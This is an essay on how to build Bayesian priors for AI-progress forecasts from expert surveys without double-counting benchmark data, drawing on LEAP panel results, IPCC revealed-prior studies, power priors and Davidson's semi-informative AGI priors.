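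Response dates are also an imperfect guide to which data the respondents used. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best score was 55% when the survey opened, and OpenAI later reported 71.7% for o3. Some written explanations for low forecasts started from the 55%, so those respondents had not used o3's result on that question, whatever day they answered. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because the organisers updated the survey's reference numbers only several weeks after it opened.

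On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, even the organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's earlier o1, so they gave the best score as 35%. Most respondents probably relied on that 35% figure, though a forecaster going only by publication dates would conclude that they had the 45% result available.

### Milestones that respondents thought were still to come

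The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a more extreme case. It asked researchers when AI would reach a series of narrow milestones. A forecaster who later scored those milestones judged that AI systems had met many of them before the questionnaire went out, yet the median answers put them in the future.

One explanation is that the respondents hadn't heard about the results. Machine learning is a large field, and someone who works on robot control or medical images may not follow what language models can do. If so, their survey answers still count as pre-data estimates, even though the results were already public.

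But some respondents may have known about the systems and thought that they fell short of the milestone. Whether an AI system can answer open-ended questions well enough, for example, is a matter of opinion, and the scorer's verdicts were personal judgements too. Any such respondents had used the data but interpreted them differently from the scorer. Others may have known that the milestone had been met but not said so, because asking when something will happen suggests that it hasn't happened yet.

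The median can't separate these groups, but it makes it implausible that AI researchers as a whole had fully absorbed the public evidence by mid-2022. A forecaster who assumed w = 1 for everyone would therefore overcorrect and discard independent information. But the experts who missed a result are not ideal sources for a prior. Their estimates are independent of the data because they weren't paying attention, so they may also have missed other things that a good forecast needs.

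### What the AI 2027 authors knew

Individual forecasters sometimes say directly what evidence they used. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence before 2030. Critics assumed that it rested on METR's time-horizon graph, published the month before. The authors replied that they had formed their views on timelines and nearly finished writing before the graph came out. One of them recalled being slightly relieved to see it. That author's median date for human-level AI had moved from 2027 to 2028, mostly for reasons other than the graph.

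If that is right, their views were independent of METR's measurements in a narrow sense. But the graph plots models such as GPT-4 and o1, which the authors had used and read about for months or years. They did not have METR's method of putting those models on a common scale. An error in METR's human baselines could not have affected their views, but a model performing surprisingly well would have influenced both their views and the graph.

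The scenario's supporting timelines forecast extends METR's trend and allows for the doubling time to shorten to about four months, so a forecaster can't use it as a prior for the same data series. To establish its authors' earlier views, a forecaster would need statements dated before March 2025, because recollections offered during an argument about the graph are weaker evidence.

Their later work shows more clearly that they knew the data. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective computing power an AI would need to automate coding. Other forecasters say that they follow METR's time horizons too. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, and uses an eight-hour horizon by the time of the post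 as an example of the very fast progress that had not happened. A forecaster who took a prior from that post and updated it on METR's results for the same models would come close to the full double counting in the invented example.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has been questioning the same people since June 2025, whereas most surveys question each expert only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public in the first three waves. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute plans monthly surveys through 2028 (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025),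 and by September 2026 it was citing results from a ninth wave in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Each wave has five or six questions, and respondents explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Where possible, the institute asks about things it can later check, and it pays prizes for accuracy.

Every question comes with background information and, where they exist, past values of the quantity. By design, then, the answers are not pre-data for those values, but a forecaster knows exactly which figures the respondents were given. For instance, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues had given a baseline of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version estimated 1.6% to 6.6%, and they now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A forecaster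 who wants to update on the revised figure can be fairly confident that it did not influence the answers, but the older figure did, and it came from much the same evidence.

The fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the forecasts clearly predate that score. I am less sure how much a forecaster should learn from it. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

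### From the first wave to the eighth

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, repeating a question from the first wave in summer 2025. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch").

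The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| | Average level, first wave | Average level, eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

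The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved up from "decade" to "century".

Matching individuals removes the main weakness of the o3 comparison, because a change in who answers can't produce these shifts. This matters because the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. If the experts who left had been the sceptics, the average would have risen without anybody changing their mind.

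A forecaster also has two dated priors to choose from. The first-wave answers predate the data on AI models released after summer 2025, but the eighth-wave answers mostly don't. To update on those models' results, a forecaster would start with the first-wave answers. A forecaster who would rather leave the interpretation of those results to the experts can start with the eighth-wave answers and update only on later results.

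The difference between the waves doesn't show what caused it. In those nine months panelists could have read new benchmark results, used new models, seen AI companies' revenue grow or talked to colleagues. They could also have read the panel's own results, which the institute published in November 2025. If a superforecaster raised a forecast after learning that the experts' forecasts were higher, the change adds no new evidence about AI and makes the two groups less independent of each other.

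Some of the movement is probably noise. During a period of rapid AI progress, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, but 11% moved down by more than one. A few may have had good reasons to expect less, while others may have forgotten their first answers or read the scale differently. Such inconsistency should move about as many people up as down, so the averages are more reliable than the individual changes. However, the averages can't show how much of the change came from METR's results and how much came from everything else.

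The eighth wave also asked directly about METR's time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate, which gives shorter horizons than the usual 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, just over eight months later. That is 1.18 doublings, or about one every seven months, the rate METR published in its original paper. The experts seem to have relied heavily on the long-run trend rather than the faster growth of 2025.

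Their longer-range forecast was quite different. The median expert gave even odds that an AI system would reach eight hours by 2030. Counting to the middle of that year, this implies a doubling time of about 21 months, whereas a steady seven-month doubling would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The medians for the two questions may come from different experts, but the contrast is large. For the next few months these experts mostly repeated the trend, so combining their answer with it would be double counting, but their answer for 2030 adds a good deal of judgement.

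On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that could have known that AI had nearly reached the median forecast for December. The pooled medians don't distinguish these people from the rest, but the dates of individual answers would.

### The dispute over the scenario question

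A prior can go badly wrong when the number in it isn't what it appears to be, as one of the panel's most quoted results shows. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no scenario with less progress, which Bouchard argued could bias answers upwards, even among sophisticated respondents.

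One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes. The author agreed that the report should have made this clear, and mentioned that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025. So the panelists disagreed about the present as well as the future, much like the respondents and the scorer of the 2022 milestones. Giving everyone the same baseline figures doesn't prevent this, because no figure can establish whether AI can already do half of those jobs.

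The other objection was more damaging. The survey had not asked for the probability of rapid progress at all. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), showed that the two can be far apart. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose that a panelist expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. If p is the panelist's probability of rapid progress, the expected share is

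share = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

A panelist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should then answer 36%, and one who answers 23% would think it only 4% likely. The answer equals the probability only if the panelist expects the whole panel to get it right.

Some panelists may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked. The scenarios take up more than three pages, and a superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

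The institute also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. There would then be no agreed outcome for scoring a direct probability, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what everyone else will say. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many questions, which titotal accepted. These are good reasons to include the question, but a predicted share of votes is still not a probability. Titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored. Until the panel does that, a forecaster should leave this result out of a prior and use the questions about measurable quantities.

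### Checking a survey before using it

A forecaster first needs to know when the survey opened and closed and, ideally, when each person answered. Comparing these dates with the release dates of the models in the data can rule out double counting. Surveys that ask for forecasts of a particular year make this easy. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a second round of the AI Digest survey and says that its team found it useful to record forecasts in advance. The forecaster also needs a record of the materials that respondents saw, since the Cybench and SWE-bench figures were both out of date for part of the survey period.

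Written explanations are the best evidence of which data people used. In the first wave of the expert panel, one respondent defended the moderate scenario by extending METR's trend to 2030, when it would reach tasks that take people weeks or months, so their answer clearly incorporates the time-horizon data. Most explanations are less helpful. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that respondents to the AI Digest survey gave for their forecasts of AI companies' revenue, to check whether they had understood the question. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to revenue over the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Similarly, if someone writes only that they extrapolated previous trends, we can't tell which data they used.

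A forecaster running a new survey can ask respondents whether they already knew the data. This question should come after the estimate, because mentioning METR's graph beforehand would make respondents think of it. Asking for a fact as well as a yes or no helps, because someone who says they know the graph but puts the doubling time at two years hasn't absorbed it. For a milestone, the survey can ask whether AI has already reached it before asking when it will, which would have cleared up most of the confusion over the 2022 answers.

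An expert may have seen the data without using them, so the most informative question is how their estimate would change if METR had found a doubling time of 10 months instead of 5. An expert who wouldn't change anything has w close to zero. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so the answer is only a rough guide, but the table above suggests that a rough guide is enough.

Forecasters can compare early and late respondents even in old surveys, provided that the organisers kept the date of each answer. The forecaster splits the answers at the date of an important result and checks whether the later ones are closer to it. The two groups should be similar in things such as field, experience and general expectations about AI. A question unrelated to the result is a useful control. If late respondents answer that one differently too, the groups probably contained different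 kinds of people. With a panel, the forecaster can compare the same people's answers before and after the result.

A gap between the groups is evidence that people used the result, but the lack of one is harder to interpret. The late respondents may have missed the news or dismissed it. The early ones may have expected it, in which case their forecasts already allowed for it without any double counting. Small groups can also differ by chance. If estimates have a log standard deviation of 0.95, as the 50% dates for all tasks did in 2023, two groups of 50 people would differ by a factor of about 1.2 by chance alone. A comparison that small can reveal the effect of a shock like o3, but not the gradual influence of a graph that experts have been looking at for a year.

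## Removing known data from an expert estimate

If experts have fully accounted for METR's measurements in estimating a doubling time of 5.4 months, a forecaster can use their estimate unchanged and update only on models released later.

That isn't enough for someone who wants to replace the data the experts used. For example, METR's January 2026 revision re-measured models such as GPT-4, so an opinion from 2025 reflects horizons that METR has since corrected. A forecaster who thinks the experts trusted the data too much has the same problem. Both need to know what the experts would have thought without the data.

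### Running Bayes' rule backwards

Bayes' rule connects the prior, the likelihood and the posterior, so any two of them determine the third. *The role of data and priors in estimating climate sensitivity* (Ikefuji, Magnus and Vasnev, 2023) uses this to work out the "revealed prior", the prior someone must have started from to reach a published conclusion from known data.

For normal distributions, updating adds precisions, so the reverse calculation subtracts them. As before, let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the data alone. Let μ₂ and σ₂ be those of the experts' stated view, with everything on the log scale. Then

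prior precision = 1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁²

prior mean = (μ₂/σ₂² − μ₁/σ₁²) / (1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁²)

In the invented example, the experts' stated view has a precision of 28.22 and the data have a precision of 25. The prior's precision is the difference, 3.22, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.557. The prior mean is (28.22 × 1.6886 − 25 × 1.6094) / 3.22 = 2.303, or 10 months. The subtraction recovers the experts' original prior, including its interval of 4 to 25 months.

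The method works only if the experts' distribution is narrower than the data alone would justify (σ₂ < σ₁). Someone who follows Bayes' rule with normal distributions always meets this condition, because adding a prior can only increase the precision. Real experts can easily fail it if they distrust the data or are just cautious, because they may then state a wider interval than the data imply. In that case the prior precision is negative, and no prior fits.

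### The priors behind two IPCC reports

Ikefuji and colleagues tried the method on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They treated the published conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as the posterior and the studies behind that conclusion as the data.

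They first had to turn the IPCC's wording into curves. The fifth report (2013) called a sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5 °C "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of about two-thirds, and made two statements about more extreme values. A lognormal curve with a median of 2.92 °C and a log standard deviation of 0.53 fits all three statements reasonably well. For the sixth report (2021), they chose a median of 3.16 °C and a log standard deviation of 0.27.

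Combining the studies was harder. The fifth report drew on fifteen studies, and Ikefuji and colleagues dropped one as an outlier. If the other fourteen were independent, their combined log standard deviation would be 0.27, far below the IPCC's 0.53. For the four lines of evidence in the sixth report, it would be 0.10, against the IPCC's 0.27, so the condition fails in both cases.

But the studies aren't independent. They estimate the same quantity, often from similar data, so they share errors, as survey respondents do. Ikefuji and colleagues assumed an equal correlation between every pair of studies and found that the condition holds only for correlations above 0.83 in the fifth report and 0.88 in the sixth. The table shows the medians for two correlations they considered plausible.

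| Report | Assumed correlation | Studies combined | Recovered prior | IPCC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0.90 | 3.4 °C | 2.30 °C | 2.92 °C |
| Fifth | 0.95 | 3.4 °C | 2.72 °C | 2.92 °C |
| Sixth | 0.90 | 2.9 °C | 5.27 °C | 3.16 °C |
| Sixth | 0.95 | 2.8 °C | 3.45 °C | 3.16 °C |

They concluded that the scientists' prior was too low in the fifth report and too high in the sixth. The sixth report's prior is above the studies' estimates at correlations of both 0.95 and 0.90, but its size depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured. The prior median is 3.45 °C at the higher correlation and 5.27 °C at the lower one.

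For the fifth report, it is uncertain even whether the scientists' prior was above or below the IPCC's conclusion. *The perception of climate sensitivity* (Ikefuji and Magnus, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used the same IPCC conclusion and the same fifteen studies, but assumed that the combined studies had a median between 2.2 and 3.0 °C. It put the prior at 3 to 4 °C, above the IPCC's conclusion. The version from three years later combined the studies differently and put the prior below it.

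The 2023 paper also uses a questionable measure of the width of the combined studies. The formula calls for the variance of the combined estimate, but Ikefuji and colleagues use the average variance of the individual studies. They also list the variance of the combined estimate, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of at most 0.06 for the fifth report and 0.22 for the sixth. Both are narrower than the IPCC's conclusions, so with that measure they could not have recovered a prior at any correlation. There is a case for a wider measure because, according to the 2020 paper, each study used its own methods and period, and the reported error bars leave out the differences between studies. But the width of the data is then a judgement, and the recovered prior depends on it.

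The same problem would arise with AI experts who have followed METR's time horizons and a dozen benchmarks. Most of these measurements cover the same few models from the same few companies, so a forecaster who treated them as independent would subtract far too much precision from the experts' estimates.

### How fragile the result is

The next table repeats the subtraction for the invented example, always with a stated median of 5.4 months but with slightly different widths.

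| Stated log standard deviation | Stated 90% interval (months) | Recovered median (months) | Recovered 90% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.180 | 4.0 to 7.3 | 7.6 | 3.8 to 15 |
| 0.188 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10 | 4 to 25 |
| 0.195 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 25 | 5.9 to 105 |
| 0.199 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 14,000 | 530 to 370,000 |
| 0.200 or more | 3.9 to 7.5, or wider | none | none |

No expert can state an interval this precisely. The last two widths that give an answer are the same when rounded to a tenth of a month, yet one implies a prior of two years and the other a prior of more than a thousand. If the expert rounded to whole months, "4 to 7" would give a prior median of just under 7 months, and "4 to 8" would give no prior.

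The central estimate is just as sensitive to small errors. The gap between the recovered prior and the data equals the gap between the stated view and the data, divided by the prior's share of the total precision. In the example that share is 11%, so any error in the stated median is multiplied by almost nine on the log scale. If an expert rounded 5.4 months up to 6, the recovered prior median would be 25 months.

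So the method works best when the experts relied heavily on their prior and worst when they relied mostly on the data, which is when double counting is most serious. A strange result may also come from a faulty input. Ikefuji, Magnus and Yamagata (2024), in *Revealing priors from posteriors with an application to inflation forecasting*, recovered a Bank of England prior of −1.31% for UK inflation a year after the first Covid-19 lockdown, which they call "hard-to-believe". The Bank had published no probability forecast that quarter, so they built one, taking the centre from a scenario in the Bank's report and the width from the following quarter's forecast.

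The error matters less if the forecaster is only replacing one good dataset with another. Suppose METR corrected its data and the new estimate was 7 months, as precise as the old one. The true prior of 10 months would then give a posterior of 7.3 months, and the mistaken prior of 25 months would give 7.5. The subtraction that shifts the recovered prior so far also makes it very wide, so it has little influence once accurate data are added. The recovered prior is much more dangerous for questions with little data, or when someone quotes it as what the experts "really" believed.

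### Going back to an older survey

An estimate from a survey that predates the data doesn't need the data removed, but it also leaves out what researchers have since learned about the cost of computing and how models improve with more training.

Old opinions can also differ from the prior the same people would give later. If the IPCC had used the conclusion of its fifth report as the prior for its sixth, that prior would have had a median of 2.92 °C. At a correlation of 0.95, Ikefuji and colleagues instead recovered a narrower prior with a median of 3.45 °C. They calculated that only further evidence centred on 3.95 °C could explain the change, and doubted that eight years of climate news and political pressure amounted to that. They suspect that the scientists overcorrected for a prior that had been too low. Part of the gap may also come from the method, given how much the recovered priors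 vary.

A forecaster can allow for an old survey's age by widening its distribution. In the invented example, the data are good enough that outdated estimates do little harm. Doubling the experts' log standard deviation cuts their weight from 11% to 3% but moves the posterior only from 5.4 months to 5.1.

### Counting the data fractionally

A forecaster who knows roughly how much the experts used the data can update on the remaining evidence. If the experts used a share w, the forecaster raises the likelihood to the power 1 − w, so that the data count once in total.

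In the earlier example, the experts gave the data a weight (w) of 0.2 and estimated 6.6 months. Applying the data at the remaining weight of 0.8 gives the correct estimate of 5.4 months, with an interval of 4.0 to 7.4. A forecaster who wrongly guesses that w is 0.5 gets 5.6 months (3.9 to 8.0). If the experts had in fact used the data fully, the same guess would give 5.3 months (4.1 to 6.8). These errors are small because the forecaster doesn't try to recover the prior, which would require dividing by a small difference.

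Statisticians use the same device, the power prior, to combine a clinical trial with an older one. They raise the older trial's likelihood to a power, or weight, between 0, which ignores it, and 1, which counts it in full. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that the data help little in choosing this weight. They took two trials comparing the same pair of drugs, with almost identical results (risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17), and gave every weight between 0 and 1 the same prior probability. The data hardly changed that distribution. Even with infinitely large trials in perfect agreement, the average weight would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. Two trials provide only one comparison, however many patients each has, so the weight depends mostly on the analyst's judgement.

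Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best weight:

weight = d / (2ND + d)

Here d is the number of parameters, N is the size of the older sample, and D measures how much the older population differs from the current one. With one parameter, 100 older observations and D = 0.01, the weight is one third, so the old sample counts as 33 observations. At that value of D, the old sample could never count as more than 50 observations, however large it was.

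This formula is unsuitable for correcting double counting. Reznik assumes that the two samples are independent and applies the discount for differences between them. Data that an expert has already seen are identical to the data the forecaster will apply, so D is zero and the formula gives full weight. The main drawback of this approach is that the forecaster has to estimate w from survey dates, written explanations and follow-up questions.

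### Splitting the data

The forecaster can also show the experts some of the data and update their estimate only on the rest. The prior can then depend on the first part to any degree. Forecasters of AI progress can split the data by release date, for example by fitting a trend only to models released after the survey.

Dropping the earlier data makes a fitted growth rate less precise, by more than one might expect. The precision of a fitted trend is proportional to the number of models and to the square of the period they cover. Keeping only the later half of an evenly spaced series halves the number of models and the length of the period, which leaves an eighth of the precision. In the invented example, the data's precision would fall from 25 to about 3.1, slightly less than the experts'. The posterior estimate would then be 7.1 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 13.7.

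Withholding every second model would preserve more precision, but it wouldn't make the experts' estimate independent, because anyone who knows half the models in a smooth series can guess where the others lie. Reznik's analysis also supports discounting a whole older dataset over using a subset of the same effective size at full weight, since the discarded observations would have reduced the noise. Forecasters who can wait, though, lose only time by splitting the data, because they can write down a prior today and use models that don't exist yet as the second half.

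### Asking about hypothetical results

In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues ask experts what they would conclude from various results, then find the prior that best explains the answers. For example, suppose an expert imagines a noisy study, with a log standard deviation of 0.557, that finds a doubling time of 5 months. The expert says their estimate would then be 7 months. If the study had found 20 months, their estimate would be 14 months.

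The imagined result quadrupled and the expert's answer doubled, which is half as large a change on the log scale, so the expert is giving the study and the prior equal weight. The first answer, 7 months, therefore lies midway on the log scale between 5 months and the prior median, which makes the prior median 7²/5 = 9.8 months. An expert with the 10-month prior of the invented example would answer 7.07 and 14.1 months before rounding, so rounding barely affects the estimate here. Subtraction was fragile because the real data were so precise that the experts' views retained little of the prior. With a hypothetical study, the forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing how noisy the study is.

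Ouyang and colleagues tested the method with ten clinicians connected with a trial of walking exercises for stroke patients. They wanted a prior for the change between 2021 and 2022 in the average distance that patients under usual care could walk in six minutes. The clinicians gave only a best estimate for each of sixteen scenarios. One scenario had no data, and the other fifteen paired each sample size (10, 30 or 100 patients) with each observed change (−30, −10, 0, 10 or 30 metres). The researchers then searched for the normal prior whose posteriors came closest to the sixteen answers.

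At first, many of the answers didn't fit any single prior well. The typical discrepancy between an expert's answers and the best-fitting prior ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 metres, and was below 3 metres for only three experts. Each expert received a table of the discrepancies and an explanation of what consistent answers would look like. Seven revised their answers, including five who had started with discrepancies of about 6 metres or more. Four of those five reduced their discrepancies to below 4 metres. Most of the recovered priors changed only modestly. The exception was the prior of an expert who seems to have misunderstood the task, whose mean went from 0.9 to −26.7 metres.

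An expert's answers can be consistent but still poor. The most consistent expert had a prior standard deviation of 0.2 metres, which meant being nearly certain that almost nothing had changed, and Ouyang and colleagues doubted that this was justified. Some experts also reported feeling pressured to revise. The trial shows that the procedure is feasible, but it didn't compare the method with other kinds of elicitation, so it doesn't show that the method gives better priors.

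The clinicians also had an advantage over AI experts because they hadn't seen any outcome data from the trial. An AI expert who knows METR's graph has to imagine that it looked different, and hindsight can bias the answers. The method also requires new interviews, so it can't be applied to a survey that has already closed.

### The case for making priors after seeing data

All of these methods treat knowledge of the data as contamination. In the blog post *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, dynomight argues that people often need to see the data to know which possibilities need a prior.

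The example is whether aliens have visited Earth. Suppose someone starts with a 50% prior that they have. The evidence consists of pilots' reports and grainy videos, but no clear pictures. This evidence seems about equally improbable whether or not aliens have visited, so the posterior is also 50%, which dynomight finds absurd.

The conclusion changes with finer categories:

| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? | Posterior |
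|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence | 41% | no | 0% |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence | 9% | yes | 90% |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | no | 0% |
| Aliens who allow only bad videos | 1% | yes | 10% |

The prior for aliens is still 50%, but the posterior is now 10%. The first analysis went wrong because it gave the evidence the same probability under "aliens" as under "no aliens", even though only a very unlikely kind of alien fits it. Before seeing the videos, nobody would have thought of aliens who allow only bad ones. In dynomight's view, the practical solution is to look at the data, work out which categories matter, and then ask how probable they would have seemed without the data.

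One commenter objected that the model had changed, not the prior for aliens, and that statisticians have many established ways to expand a model. A prior that depends on the data no longer follows the laws of probability, so it loses the guarantees that make Bayesian reasoning attractive, such as protection against accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose. It also favours whichever model the analyst happened to build, as if all the others had a probability of zero. The commenter thought that such methods look good when everyone already knows the answer, but make the error worse when the data are misleading, and suggested splitting the data or averaging over several models instead.

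Dynomight replied that the post aimed to explain existing ideas without technical language. Dynomight also denied recommending that people ignore the problem or endorsing double counting. The critic still thought the post should have discussed the drawbacks and the alternatives, but accepted that a little incoherence can be harmless and that sticking to a model that makes no sense is also bad.

I think dynomight is right about the categories and the critic is right about the probabilities. Nobody had the category of a 50% time horizon in 2016, so a forecaster has to choose some of the questions after seeing the data. Few people would have assigned probability in advance to AI systems that finish day-long programming tasks but can't design a useful evaluation. The danger is in choosing the new category's prior after seeing the data. Suppose someone notices that the doubling time has shortened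 and adds the hypothesis that progress is accelerating, which makes the data five times as probable as steady growth does. A 10% prior on acceleration gives a posterior of 36%, while a 50% prior, which may seem modest to someone looking at the graph, gives 83%. An older forecast that discussed acceleration would be a better source for the prior than the forecaster's own sense of what used to seem plausible.

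### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers have argued about a related puzzle since 1980, when Clark Glymour asked how a fact already known could support a new theory. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) examines his example, Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew that the orbit deviated from Newton's predictions long before Einstein explained the deviation with general relativity in 1915, and physicists took his explanation as strong support for the theory. But a known fact has probability 1, whatever the theory. Bayes' rule would therefore multiply the theory's probability by 1/1, and the orbit would not support it.

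The usual reply is to ask how probable the fact would have been if nobody had known it. The philosopher Colin Howson proposed removing the evidence from what one knows and then updating on it, which *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) calls "subtracting the data". Ikefuji and colleagues do this numerically. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also argues that old evidence can support a new theory, but warns that someone who has fitted the theory to known facts may overestimate how well it would have predicted them.

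Removing one fact is hard if many of a person's other beliefs came from it. Someone who has used language models every day since 2023 has changed their mind about many things because of it, including which questions about AI are worth asking. There may be no definite answer to what that person would now believe about the doubling time if the models had never been released.

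## Ranges from models of AI development

Experts cannot forget the last few years of AI progress, but a modeller can list every input to a model so that others can check whether capability data are among them. The simplest model uses little more than the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI. More detailed models estimate how much computation such a system would need and when someone could afford it. The results of all these models depend mostly on a few numbers that someone has to choose because they cannot be found in any record.

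### Counting failed years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson asks what they should have believed in 2021 about the chance of AGI in the years ahead. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

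He starts from a rule that Laplace proposed for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assigns equal probability to every value of that chance. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year of AI research is a trial, then after n failed years there is one imaginary success among n + 2 observations, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

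Davidson generalises the rule by letting the chance in the first year be any number p. The imaginary success then comes with 1/p − 1 imaginary failures, and after n failed years the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/p)

The chance of failing that year is therefore (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + 1/p). For the year after, n is larger by one, so the denominator of each year's fraction is the numerator of the next. Multiplying the fractions for m years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

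chance of failing m more times = (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

Subtracting this from one gives

chance of success within m years = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

By 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, and Davidson estimated the probability that they would succeed by the end of 2036, 16 years later. Laplace's rule sets p, the probability of success in the first year, to 1/2, which gives 16/81, or about 20%. Setting p to 1/300 gives 16/379, or about 4%.

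Davidson rejects the 20% because Laplace's rule starts with probabilities that are too high, which leaves its estimate too high even after 64 failures. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

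A forecaster can avoid both problems by choosing p to match a judgement about a fixed period. For example, a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years implies p = 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson based p on four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's view of their relevance |
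|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

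The third group works as a check, because if every such project had a high annual chance of success, we should expect far more breakthroughs per decade than happen. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

The start date matters much less. With p = 1/300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years without it, which lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The failure so far is therefore weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance well below 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

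The definition of a trial makes a bigger difference. Davidson also defined trials as percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest systems. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% with the first of these definitions and 15% with the second, because he expected both inputs to grow quickly and produce many trials. His final estimate, which gives 30% of the initial weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 are 1% and 18%.

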